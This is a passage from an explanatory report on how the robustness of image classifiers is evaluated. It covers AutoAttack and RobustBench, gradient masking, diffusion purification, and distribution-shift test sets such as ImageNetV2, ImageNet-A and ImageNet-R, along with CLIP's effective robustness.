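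Certification proves mathematically that no change within the limit can alter the label a classifier gives an image. The share of images that are correctly classified and have such a proof is a lower bound on robust accuracy. Croce and colleagues leave these bounds out of RobustBench because they are often far too low, especially for networks not trained for certification.

### The four attacks in AutoAttack

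AutoAttack combines four attacks with fixed settings, so evaluators do not have to tune anything. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes it as the standard tool.

The first attack is APGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size, with cross-entropy as the loss. It fails on some networks for a purely numerical reason. Suppose a network's three highest scores for a picture are 9, 6 and 3, and the highest is for the correct label. That label's probability is about 95%, and the gradient gives APGD a useful direction. Multiplying all the network's scores by ten would not change its labels, but it would bring the probability so close to 1 that a computer would usually round it to exactly 1. The gradient would then be zero, and APGD would have no direction to follow.

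The second attack is APGD with a loss that avoids this problem, the difference of logits ratio. "Logits" are the network's raw scores. With $f_{(1)}$ and $f_{(3)}$ for the highest and third-highest score, the ratio is

$$\frac{f_y(x) - \max_{k \neq y} f_k(x)}{f_{(1)}(x) - f_{(3)}(x)}$$

The attack lowers this ratio, and the network mislabels the image once the ratio falls below zero. For scores of 9, 6 and 3, the ratio is (9 − 6)/(9 − 3), or 0.5. It is also 0.5 for scores of 90, 60 and 30, so rescaling the scores no longer protects the network.

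FAB, the third attack, looks for the smallest change that leads to a wrong label, and the attack succeeds if that change is within the limit. APGD instead raises the loss as far as it can within the limit. Square, the fourth attack, tries random changes and keeps those that help. It uses no gradients, so it can succeed where gradients are useless.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. To save time, each attack runs only on the images that the earlier ones did not fool. An invented run on 1,000 images might go as follows:

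| Stage | Images still labelled correctly | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before any attack | 800 | 80.0% |
| After APGD with cross-entropy | 550 | 55.0% |
| After APGD with the logits ratio | 510 | 51.0% |
| After FAB and Square | 509 | 50.9% |

The robust accuracy is 50.9%, measured over all 1,000 images, so the 200 that the network mislabels before any attack count as errors. FAB and Square fooled the network on only one more image, but they were run only on the 510 images that had survived both versions of APGD. On their own, they might have fooled it on hundreds.

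Some researchers shorten the test. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB as too weak to matter and runs the gradient attacks for 40 steps instead of 100, which gives scores about 0.5% above RobustBench's. This doesn't affect comparisons within one paper, where every model gets the same test, but the difference is enough to change a model's rank on a leaderboard.

### Gradient masking and adaptive attacks

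Gradient masking occurs when a defence makes the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. For example, a defence might round every brightness value to a multiple of 16 before passing the image to the network. A pixel usually rounds to the same value after a tiny change, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD makes no progress. But a change of 8 can still move a pixel to the next multiple of 16, and the network itself is as easy to fool as before.

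Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, showed that this was a general problem with published defences. Many had scored well only because they masked their gradients, and stronger attacks broke them (recounted in Yu, Su and Zhu, 2026, *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*). Two of the techniques for getting around gradient masking are still in use. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) runs the real defence on the image, but computes the gradient using a smooth approximation of any step that has no useful gradient, such as rounding. Expectation over transformation (EOT) handles randomised defences by averaging the gradient over many runs.

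Both are used in adaptive attacks, in which the evaluator studies one defence, works out why standard attacks fail on it and designs an attack to overcome that. By 2020, researchers who proposed defences often ran adaptive attacks themselves. According to Croce and colleagues, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) re-examined several of these defences and broke many of them with new attacks. Tramèr and colleagues also showed that EOT is not always enough against defences that use randomness. A developer's failure to break their own defence is therefore weak evidence that it works.

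Croce and colleagues describe a case in which AutoAttack overestimated the robustness of a defence. The defence's developers had reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack lowered this to 18.50%, and more than ten points of the drop came from Square, which ran after the gradient attacks. This is suspicious because Square does not use the network's gradients, and attacks that do should be stronger. When Croce and colleagues ran Square from 30 random starts instead of one, accuracy fell to 7.40%.

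AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient attacks. The invented run above would not trigger this warning, since Square lowered accuracy by at most 0.1 points. Another automatic check for masking, in *Auto-ART* (2026), caught 11 of 12 set-ups known to mask gradients, though with so few cases the true detection rate could be anywhere from 64% to 100%.

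### RobustBench's rules for entries

Adaptive attacks test an unusual defence more reliably than a fixed test does, but they take time and skill, and two evaluators may design different ones. RobustBench therefore accepts only networks on which a fixed test should work, which excludes those with zero gradients, random components or optimisation during classification. Networks with random components can also give the same picture different labels on different runs, which changes the definition of robust accuracy.

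A new entry must also have a publicly available paper, and its developers must share the trained network with the organisers, though not necessarily with the public. The organisers then run AutoAttack themselves. They can temporarily list a network based on its developers' own AutoAttack result, but they mark the entry as unverified and may remove it if the developers never share the network.

Anyone can submit a stronger attack on a listed network through a form in the project's code repository. One column of the leaderboard shows the accuracy under AutoAttack, and another, labelled "best known", shows the lowest accuracy from any evaluation. Croce and colleagues accept that their exclusions may bias the leaderboard, and promise to lift them if a reliable standard test for the excluded designs appears.

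### Standings in 2026

The second column determines which model ranks first on two leaderboards. The figures below come from RobustBench's CIFAR-10 page as of 2 April 2026 and its CIFAR-100 page as of 3 April. CIFAR-100 is a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 categories. Both pages use an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255.

| Dataset and network | Rank | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Best known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
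| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 1 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, the same with MeanSparse | 2 | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 1 | 75.22% | 42.67% | 42.66% |
| CIFAR-100, the same with MeanSparse | 2 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

MeanSparse is an operator added to a network after training. Under AutoAttack alone, it seems to raise the accuracy of the leading CIFAR-10 network by about 1.6 points and that of the leading CIFAR-100 network by about 2.1. Under APGD with BPDA, both gains disappear and the modified networks score slightly below the originals. Both modified networks had met the entry rules, so the rules do not guarantee that AutoAttack is accurate to within a point or two.

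The leading CIFAR-10 model, which was trained on 300 million extra synthetic images, has an accuracy of 73.71% under attack. The leader in 2021 had 66.56%, so the best result has improved by about seven points in five years. Changing each pixel by at most 8 brightness levels still lowers the current leader's accuracy by 20 points.

The average entry is much weaker. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports a mean robust accuracy of 53.44% for the 98 networks on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard. The 30 ImageNet networks, tested at 4/255, average 73.12% clean accuracy and 46.69% robust accuracy. Bunzel names MeanSparse as the most robust CIFAR-10 network based on the AutoAttack column, but a different network ranks first in the column for best known robust accuracy.

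Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, ran AutoAttack on ten ImageNet networks, using 1,000 pictures for each. Four had an accuracy above 50% under attack, and the best reached 53.9%. The ten are a selection from the full leaderboard, so its top score may be higher.

Robust networks also tend to be less accurate on clean images. Bunzel compared each ImageNet entry with the same design trained in the ordinary way and found an average drop of 8.5 points. The ordinary networks were trained with the original recipes rather than improved later ones, so the gap to a well-trained ordinary network is probably larger. The difference varies widely between entries, with one 0.4 points more accurate than its ordinary counterpart and another 20.5 points less accurate.

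### Whether the attacks are too easy to detect

Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* that attacks at 8/255 are unrealistically strong. They say that such changes leave a regular trace in the image, so a simple program could reject it before it does any harm.

Their detector uses a Fourier transform, which breaks a picture down into coarse and fine repeating patterns. A random forest, a standard method that combines many decision trees, then learns to tell clean pictures from attacked ones by the strength of each pattern. The attacks targeted an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 with no adversarial training. Lorenz and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the network and also escaped the detector:

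| Attack | Fools the network, CIFAR-10 | Also escapes the detector, CIFAR-10 | Also escapes the detector, ImageNet at 32 × 32 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 100.0% | 0.0% | 11.0% |
| PGD | 99.3% | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| DeepFool | 100.0% | 53.3% | 53.0% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 100.0% | 42.7% | 48.3% |

DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner are older attacks that look for the smallest change that fools the classifier, and the detector does little better than guessing on them. AutoAttack becomes easier to detect as images get larger. On ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, only 4.3% of AutoAttack's images evade detection. Lorenz and colleagues found that the other attacks still did better than AutoAttack against the detector when $\varepsilon$ was lowered.

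The experiment shows that AutoAttack is a poor model of an attacker who wants to stay hidden. The experiment is weaker evidence against the benchmark, for three reasons. First, AutoAttack's images were made without regard to the detector. An attacker who knew about the detector could search for images that fool both it and the classifier, but Lorenz and colleagues did not try this. Second, their classifier was undefended, so DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner needed only tiny changes to fool it. A robust classifier would force both attacks to make larger changes, which would probably be easier to detect. Third, the detector's published scores on CIFAR-10 imply that it wrongly rejects about 8% of clean images, if the test contained as many clean images as attacked ones.

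Lorenz and colleagues want the test to estimate practical risk, while Croce and colleagues want to know whether any permitted change can fool the network. Croce and colleagues warn that a good score does not guarantee safety in use. They assume that a change of 8/255 leaves an image's true label unchanged, but Lorenz and colleagues suspect that AutoAttack alters images "beyond reasonable class boundaries". Experiments described later in this report, on how people see such images, bear on this disagreement.

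### Diffusion-based purification

The opposite complaint is that AutoAttack is too weak against defences that clean up a picture before classifying it. DiffPure, the best-known of these, adds noise to the picture and then removes it with a diffusion model, a network that generates pictures by removing noise step by step. The aim is to remove the attacker's changes along with the noise. Its developers reported a robust accuracy of 70.64% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. According to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025), later experiments found that such gains were overestimated.

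*DiffAttack* (2023) gives three reasons why AutoAttack is less effective against diffusion-based purification. The gradient has to pass back through every denoising step and may shrink towards zero or grow extremely large. Storing all the steps takes a lot of memory. The added noise is also random, so the gradient differs from run to run.

To save memory, DiffPure's developers used the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving an equation numerically instead of storing every step. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) questioned this choice because the result depends on the quality of the solver. *Test-time Adversarial Defense with Opposite Adversarial Path and High Attack Time Cost* (2024) kept AutoAttack but called the adjoint method many times to approximate the gradient more finely, and DiffPure's measured accuracy fell markedly. The defence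 was the same in both tests, so the earlier, higher score came partly from a poor gradient.

*ADBM* (2024) recommends a different test, which uses PGD with the exact gradient of the whole process, many rounds, and EOT over many random runs. The program recomputes intermediate results as needed so that the test fits into memory. The test takes a lot of computation. In *Keep It Real* (2025), an attack on a weakened purifier with only nine denoising steps took two days on two high-end graphics processors. The attack reduced the purifier's worst-case accuracy to 14.1% after 100 rounds. Some of that drop may be chance, because the purifier is random and occasionally mislabels a picture that it would normally get right.

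Developers of newer purifiers have largely accepted the criticism. *NADD* (2026) limits its diffusion process to 38 steps so that full gradients are practical to compute, and tests it with PGD and EOT over 20 runs as well as with RobustBench's attacks. *AMRM-Pure* (Dou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) also uses adaptive attacks, and reports the best results so far on four datasets. Given Tramèr and colleagues' experience with developers' own tests, outside researchers need to confirm those results.

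These findings do not directly undermine the RobustBench rankings. The leaderboard's rules exclude DiffPure because it is randomised, and its 70.64% robust accuracy came from using AutoAttack on a kind of defence the leaderboard was never meant to cover. They support the exclusion, but the exclusion also means that the leaderboard cannot be used to compare the robustness of the best purifiers with that of the best adversarially trained networks.

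### Minimum-norm evaluation

Robust accuracy at 8/255 does not show whether a network would fail at 9/255 or hold out until 20/255. Scionis and colleagues propose measuring, for each image $i$, the size $d_i$ of the smallest change that causes a mistake. An image that the network mislabels from the start has $d_i = 0$. Accuracy at every limit then follows from one set of measurements:

$$\rho(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[d_i > \varepsilon]$$

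Suppose the smallest changes that make network A misclassify four images are 2, 9, 10 and 11 brightness levels, and those for network B are 5, 6, 7 and 20. If the attack can change an image by at most 4 levels, A is 75% accurate and B is 100% accurate. At a limit of 8, A is still 75% accurate, but B drops to 25%. At a limit of 15, A is 0% accurate and B is 25% accurate. Which network is more robust depends on the limit, and a leaderboard that uses a single limit shows only one of these three comparisons.

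Finding the smallest change exactly is as hard as finding the worst one, so the method runs several attacks and keeps the smallest distance that any of them finds for each image. Scionis and colleagues chose their combinations of attacks on 17 networks and tested them on 13 others. The largest combination uses up to 12,000 forward or backward passes through the network. Under the $\ell_\infty$ limit, AutoAttack used between 192 and 6,691 passes, depending on the network. It used the most on the most robust networks, where more images go through all four attacks.

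To rank networks without choosing a limit, Scionis and colleagues compute the area under each network's curve. They divide it by the area for an imaginary ideal network that, on every image, resists as long as the best real one. The resulting index, written here as a percentage, can reverse the usual order:

| Network | AutoAttack accuracy at the usual $\ell_\infty$ limit | Index over all limits |
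|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, network of Gowal and colleagues | 66.5% | 87.7 |
| CIFAR-10, network of Cui and colleagues | 67.8% | 83.8 |
| ImageNet, network of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues | 53.9% | 75.0 |
| ImageNet, best network of Singh and colleagues | 53.8% | 83.9 |

The two ImageNet networks perform about equally well at 4/255, but their index scores differ by almost nine points. When Scionis and colleagues used AutoAttack to rank the ten ImageNet networks at a range of $\ell_\infty$ limits, every network moved by at least two places. The choice of norm matters even more. A CIFAR-10 network trained against changes to a small number of pixels ranks first when tested against such changes, but its robust accuracy is 0.0% at the usual $\ell_\infty$ limit.

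At the usual $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255, AutoAttack is still the slightly stronger test. The new combinations did at least as well on only 5 of the 13 test networks and left accuracy 0.2 points higher on average, so a user who cares only about this limit has little reason to switch. These results also mildly support the leaderboard, since the two methods' scores differed by no more than 0.9 points on any test network. Under the $\ell_2$ norm, the new combinations matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 networks, leaving accuracy 1.5 points lower on average.

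That agreement has a limit, because all the attacks in the new combinations use gradients. If a network masks its gradients, these attacks will miss small harmful changes, and the measured distances will be too large. AutoAttack includes Square, which doesn't use gradients, for such cases. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge the gap and note that evaluators could add gradient-free attacks to the pool, since the method only needs a distance for each image.

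## Accuracy on newly collected photographs and drawings

Corruption tests and adversarial attacks alter existing test photographs. Five widely used test sets instead contain unaltered images that researchers collected separately from ImageNet. Each set differs from the training images in its own way, and this difference is called a distribution shift.

| Test set | Images | Main shift |
|---|---|---|
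| ImageNetV2 | New photographs, gathered by ImageNet's own procedure | As little as possible |
| ObjectNet | Everyday objects photographed for the purpose | Backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints |
| ImageNet-A | Web photographs that a ResNet-50 mislabelled | Hard cases for one kind of network |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, sculptures and other renditions | Style |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Sketch-like images | Style |

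### ImageNetV2: repeating the original collection

By 2019, researchers had been comparing models on the same ImageNet photographs for almost a decade, and the models might have become suited to those particular photographs. To test this, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019) built a new test set by the original procedure. They took photographs from Flickr that had been uploaded at around the same time as the originals. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, saw grids of 48 pictures and selected those that showed a given category. The share of workers who select an image for its category is its selection frequency. Recht and colleagues chose ten images per category, 10,000 in all, so that the selection frequencies matched those of the original validation images.

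Models typically lost 11 to 14 points of accuracy on the new images. The best one fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. These drops are too large to be chance, because the sampling error with 10,000 images is about one point. Tuning to the old test images is also an unlikely cause. If it were the cause, later models, which followed more years of tuning, should have shown smaller gains on the new images than on the old ones. Instead, each extra point on the original set came with roughly 1.1 extra points on the new one, and the models' ranking hardly changed.

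The choice of images mattered much more. Recht and colleagues assembled two further test sets from the same pool and checked all three by hand for wrong labels:

| Rule for choosing images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match the original frequencies (the standard ImageNetV2) | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Any image with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
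| The ten most often selected in each category | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

Accuracy therefore varies by 14 points between correctly labelled sets from the same source. That is about the gap between the best and worst convolutional networks in the experiment, excluding AlexNet and its equivalents.

### How much of the drop comes from selection

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, argued that the matching had failed because judgments from about ten workers per image give only a rough estimate of selection frequency. A picture selected by 8 out of 10 workers might have a true frequency of only 60%. Such overestimates are more common among unfiltered Flickr photographs, many of which are mediocre, than in ImageNet, whose photographs had already passed a similar filter. Matching by measured frequency therefore pairs ImageNet photographs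 with new ones that are, on average, slightly worse.

A simple model gives the size of the effect. Write $s$ for an image's true selection frequency, $p_1(s)$ for its distribution in ImageNet and $p_{\text{flickr}}(s)$ for its distribution in the pool. Engstrom and colleagues assume that these are two beta distributions, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, with parameters $(\alpha+1, \beta)$ and $(\alpha, \beta)$. With $n$ workers per image, the new test set then has the distribution

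$$p_{\text{new}}(s) = \frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_1(s) + \frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{flickr}}(s)$$

If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 2, ten workers produce a set that is 71% like ImageNet and 29% like the unfiltered pool. With 40 workers, the ImageNet share rises to 91%, but no finite number of workers removes the bias entirely.

Engstrom and colleagues then showed images from both sets to 40 new workers each. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for ImageNet and 80.7% for ImageNetV2, whereas Recht and colleagues had measured 71% and 73%. The original data support the same conclusion, since the accuracy gap grew from 12 to 14 points when Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five workers per image instead of ten.

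To estimate how much of the drop this explains, they reweighted ImageNetV2 to match ImageNet's selection frequencies, which reduced the average gap from 11.7 to 5.7 points. Frequencies estimated from 40 answers are still noisy, and a standard correction for that noise lowered the gap to 4.6 points. A fitted model of the true frequencies gave their final estimate of 3.6 ± 1.5 points. This last figure depends on the assumed shape of the curves, but all three methods attribute at least half of the drop to selection. The correction also weakens the argument against tuning, because each point gained on ImageNet now brings 1.01 ± 0.09 points on ImageNetV2, which is no longer clearly more than one.

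Some of the drop may come from scoring, which counts only one answer as correct for each image. A photograph of a desk can also show a keyboard and a mouse, both of which are ImageNet categories. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) reports that 23.85% of ImageNetV2 images have two valid labels and 24.03% have more than two. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) attributes a substantial part of the accuracy drop to such images being more common in ImageNetV2 than in ImageNet. This part of the drop probably overlaps with the part Engstrom and colleagues found, since an ambiguous picture may have both several valid labels and a low selection frequency, so the two can't simply be added together.

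### Human accuracy on ImageNet and ImageNetV2

If the new photographs are harder, people might do worse on them too. Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* with five trained labellers, who also co-wrote the paper. The labellers practised on other ImageNet photographs and wrote a guide to 431 of the 1,000 categories. Each then labelled 1,000 images from ImageNet and 1,000 from ImageNetV2 in random order, without knowing which set an image came from. They could consult the guide and 100 training photographs per category, and spent a median of 26 seconds on each image.

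An answer counted as correct if it matched any valid label, which removes most of the scoring problem:

| Labeller or model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| Human A | 91.9% | 91.1% |
| Human B | 94.7% | 93.9% |
| Human C | 96.2% | 96.7% |
| Human D | 95.7% | 94.8% |
| Human E | 97.3% | 96.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 84.2% | 75.7% |
| AdvProp | 93.6% | 88.3% |
| FixRes, pre-trained on a billion Instagram images | 95.5% | 89.6% |

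No labeller's accuracy changed by more than one point between ImageNet and ImageNetV2. Human D and FixRes were practically tied on ImageNet, but FixRes lost about six points on ImageNetV2 and Human D lost one. The gap was wider for inanimate objects because the labellers struggled mainly with animals, especially dog breeds. On the 590 object categories in ImageNetV2, the least accurate labeller scored 96.7% and FixRes scored 89.1%.

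These results are compatible with those of Engstrom and colleagues. Their workers looked through grids of 48 pictures, while the five labellers studied one picture at a time with reference material. A careful person can still find it easy to label a photograph that some hurried workers pass over. The selection bias may therefore explain which photographs cause the drop in accuracy, but it does not imply that people would have the same drop.

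The human figures come from only five people, who knew ImageNet far better than most. Three of them had previously reviewed the test images and labels, then avoided them for six months before practising. The earlier review probably didn't matter much, since the other two had not seen the images and also scored above 94% on both sets. The larger limitation is that ImageNetV2 was meant to contain hardly any shift, so steady human accuracy on it is weak evidence of how people would do with stranger images.

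### ObjectNet: unusual poses and backgrounds

In most photographs, objects appear in typical places and positions, so a classifier can use the surroundings as a clue. Barbu and colleagues built *ObjectNet* to remove such clues by randomising the background, the rotation of the object and the viewpoint. According to *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022), Mechanical Turk workers took the 50,000 photographs with a mobile app. The photographs cover 313 categories, but an ImageNet classifier can be scored only on the 113 that overlap with ImageNet's. Barbu and colleagues reported a performance drop of 40–45% compared with other benchmarks.

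Some of this drop comes from other things in the photographs rather than from pose. A classifier that names one of them instead of the labelled object gets no credit. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) tested this by cropping the images to the object. Accuracy rose by 10–15% over the published results, and by 20–30% over results from running the same code on the full images, but it remained far below ImageNet accuracy.

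### ImageNet-A: photographs chosen because a network failed

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, collected ordinary photographs that classifiers get wrong without any alteration. They chose 200 ImageNet categories for which a mistake would be glaring, such as confusing a Persian cat with a candle. The images came from tagged photographs on iNaturalist, a wildlife site, and on Flickr and other sites. The selection had three steps:

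1. Run two ResNet-50 networks on ten crops of every photograph. Discard it if either network labels any crop correctly or gives the correct label a probability above 15%.
2. Keep at most 15 examples of any one mix-up, such as Persian cat for lynx.
3. Pick out by hand clear photographs that show only one of the categories.

The first step cut 81,413 dragonfly photographs to 8,925, the second left 1,452 and the third left 80. The finished set has 7,500 images across all categories. DenseNet-121, which was not used to select the images, labels about 2% of them correctly, although ordinary classifiers usually reach at least 90% on normal ImageNet photographs of the same categories. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate human accuracy at about 90%, based on graduate students who had memorised the categories.

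This method of selection puts some models at a disadvantage. Suppose networks A and B are equally accurate, each mislabeling 20 of the same 100 photographs, including 10 that both get wrong. A test set made from A's 20 mistakes gives A a score of 0% and B a score of 50%, while a set made from B's mistakes reverses the scores. The selection likewise guarantees ResNet-50 a low score on ImageNet-A, and a network that makes similar mistakes will also score badly. DenseNet-121's score of 2% shows that the two designs share many weaknesses, but not how often either fails on ordinary photographs.

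*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) plots many models' accuracy on ImageNet-A against their accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs and shows a sharp bend at ResNet-50. Models weaker than ResNet-50 score close to 0.5% on ImageNet-A, about the same as random guessing. For stronger models, each extra percentage point on ImageNet comes with at least eight on ImageNet-A. A rapid rise on ImageNet-A is therefore weaker evidence of progress than it looks, because part of it comes from models becoming less like ResNet-50, which was used to select the images.

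### ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch: renditions and drawings

ImageNet's workers were instructed to avoid drawings and paintings, so a model trained only on ImageNet has seen few of them. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020) introduced ImageNet-R, which consists of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of 200 ImageNet categories. Wang, Ge and colleagues introduced ImageNet-Sketch in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (2019). It consists of sketch-like images and matches the ImageNet validation set in categories and size. Colour and surface texture are less useful in a sketch, so a classifier has to rely more on overall shape.

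Early networks did badly on sketches. In *Robust and Generalizable Visual Representation Learning via Random Convolutions* (2020), an AlexNet with ordinary training correctly classified only 10.3% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch. Training on images altered by random filters raised this to 18.1%, still below the 56.5% that AlexNet reaches on ImageNet photographs.

### Effective robustness

A model that is more accurate on ImageNet is usually more accurate on the new test sets as well. To separate the two, Taori and colleagues define effective robustness as accuracy under a shift beyond what a model's ordinary accuracy predicts:

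$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

Here $\text{acc}_1$ is model $f$'s accuracy on the original test set, $\text{acc}_2$ is its accuracy on the shifted one, and $\beta$ is the prediction. Taori and colleagues obtain $\beta$ by fitting a line through models with ordinary ImageNet training, after converting each accuracy $a$ to $\log(a/(1-a))$.

The simpler line that Recht and colleagues fitted for ImageNetV2, $\beta(x) = 1.11x - 20.2$ with accuracies in per cent, is enough for an example. Suppose two models both score 66% on ImageNetV2:

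| | Accuracy on ImageNet | Predicted on ImageNetV2 | Actual on ImageNetV2 | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 75% | 63.1% | 66% | +2.9 points |
| Model B | 80% | 68.6% | 66% | −2.6 points |

A user who only needs to label photographs like those in ImageNetV2 has no reason to prefer either model. But model A loses less accuracy than ordinary models of similar accuracy, so something in its training or design may be worth copying.

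Recht and colleagues sketched one way in which such a line could arise. Give every model a skill $s$, and let the difficulty of the test images follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. With $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution, and the assumption that a model labels an image of difficulty $\tau$ correctly with probability $\Phi(s - \tau)$, its accuracy is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{s - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + 1}}\right)$$

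If all images in a set are equally hard, $\sigma$ is zero. Raising the difficulty from 0 to 0.4 then lowers the accuracy of a model with a skill of 1 from 84% to 73%, and that of a model with a skill of 0.5 from 69% to 54%. The weaker model loses more accuracy, but neither has become less robust relative to the other. Recht and colleagues offer this only as an illustration, but it explains why a harder test set can lower every score without changing any model's effective robustness.

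A positive $\rho$ isn't always useful, because a change in training can lower accuracy on both test sets and still leave the model above the line. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is the changed model's accuracy on the shifted test set minus the original model's. The two measures can have opposite signs. On one test with neighbouring video frames, adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points, but the ResNet-50 versions had an average relative robustness of −8.5 points, so an ordinary ResNet-50 would have been the better choice.

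### Whether synthetic tests predict natural robustness

Taori and colleagues used these measures to compare 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions. Seven were natural shifts, which use unmodified images: ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-A and four sets of video frames. Most of the others were synthetic shifts, which alter images through corruptions, style transfer or small adversarial changes.

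The line fitted to ordinary accuracy accounted for practically all the variation between ordinary models on ImageNetV2 and 95% of it on ObjectNet. Methods that improved scores on corrupted or attacked images rarely lifted a model above the line. Among models with special training or extra data, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness to corruptions and −0.05 with effective robustness to attacks. A good ImageNet-C score is therefore poor evidence that a model will be accurate on new photographs.

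The correlations may be low partly because the models had so little effective robustness to predict. Among the more accurate models, the highest effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was 2.1 points. Averaging over all the corruptions also hides differences between them. Robustness to brightness changes and Gaussian blur predicted natural robustness better than robustness to most other corruptions did, but training on these two corruptions didn't improve natural robustness.

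Artistic renditions are a clear exception. In additional tests on ImageNet-R, Taori and colleagues found an effective robustness of 11.2 points for DeepAugment with AugMix, and of 22.7 points for one adversarially trained network. That network also gained 5.7 points in relative robustness, so the improvement was real. *The Many Faces of Robustness* similarly reports that synthetic augmentation improves accuracy on ImageNet-R and on photographs with real blur, and cites this as support for synthetic benchmarks. Together, the two papers show that synthetic training can help with a change of style or with blur, but that it did little for the ordinary variation in ImageNetV2.

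Extra training data was the only change that helped across several natural shifts, but the gains on photographs were small and uneven. Noisy Student, trained with 300 million additional images, lost 7.5 points on ImageNetV2 instead of the expected 8.6. Another network trained on the same 300 million images had an effective robustness of −0.23 points. When Taori and colleagues trained networks on between a half and a thirty-second of ImageNet, smaller samples lowered accuracy but left effective robustness unchanged, so the number of images alone does not seem to determine effective robustness.

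### CLIP and the similarity of its training images

CLIP, which learned from captioned web images, was the first network to rise well above the line. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) reports that CLIP has high effective robustness and loses substantially less accuracy than earlier models on many natural shifts. The paper traces this to the training data. It also repeats the point that adding more images from the same distribution does not raise effective robustness, so the kind of images is more likely to be the cause than the number.

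Training data collected from the web may include test images or close matches to them. If CLIP correctly labels a sketch of a violin, it may have trained on an almost identical sketch, or it may have learned from thousands of other sketches what drawings of objects look like. Only the second would be generalisation, and even that would not extend to a style missing from the training data. The same concern about similarity between test and training images led to the LAION-C benchmark.

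Mayilvahanan and colleagues examined both possibilities in studies from 2023 and 2024, which the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems summarises in *Comparative Vision Science*. In the first, they found that CLIP's accuracy on out-of-distribution images (kinds that are absent or rare in ordinary training data) was largely independent of how closely the test images resembled individual training images, so its success doesn't come mainly from near-copies in the training data. In the second, they trained networks on controlled sets, such as only natural photographs or only sketches. Robustness stayed limited without enough training images of the relevant kind, even at large scale.

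CLIP's advantage on drawings thus seems to depend on having trained on many drawings, though not on those in the test. The line $\beta$ comes from models trained on ImageNet, for which sketches are unfamiliar. CLIP's training distribution includes sketches, so its effective robustness, or height above that line, partly measures how much smaller the shift is for CLIP. The advantage is still useful to someone who needs to classify sketches, but it doesn't guarantee similar robustness on kinds of images that are rare on the web.

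### Comparisons since 2025

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* uses ImageNet-R as one of six tests of 36 models, which were trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. The paper reports attack success rates, the share of correctly labelled images that a model mislabels after they are altered. ImageNet-R has no unaltered originals, so the rate for this test is the relative drop in accuracy from ordinary photographs to renditions. For example, a drop from 80% to 60% gives a rate of 25%.

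The best model, the largest version of DINOv2, had an average rate of 10.3% over the six tests. Swinv2-L, which was trained on far fewer images, all from the full ImageNet collection, had an average of 16.8%. These averages combine renditions with corruptions, coloured masks and pasted objects, so they can't be compared with accuracy on ImageNet-R alone. They suggest that the best recent models lose much less accuracy than older ones when images change.

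A tenfold increase in training images was associated with an average rate 3.2 points lower, and a tenfold increase in model size with an average rate 13.4 points lower. Larger models also tended to have more training data, so these figures don't separate the effects of the two. Most CLIP models did worse than expected for the size of their training sets, possibly because the captions and images collected from the web are of lower quality. DINOv2, trained on a curated collection, slightly outperformed SigLIP models trained on roughly 155 times as much data.

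## Human and model accuracy on the same distorted images

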